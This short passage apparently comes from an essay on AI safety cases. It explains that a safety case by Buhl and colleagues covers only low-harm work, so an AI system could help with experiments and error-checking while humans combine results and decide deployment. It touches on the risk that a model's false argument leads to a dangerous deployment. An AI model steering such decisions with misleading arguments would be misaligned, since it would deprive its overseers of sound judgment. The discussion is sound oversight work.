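Even a complete version of this safety case would not cover the decision about the ten pages. Buhl and colleagues limit it to work where a few errors can do little harm, and deploying a dangerous model because of one false argument could do great harm. A laboratory could still use such a system for many of the smaller tasks behind the ten pages, such as designing experiments and checking the analysis for mistakes. Somebody else would have to combine the results and decide whether to deploy.
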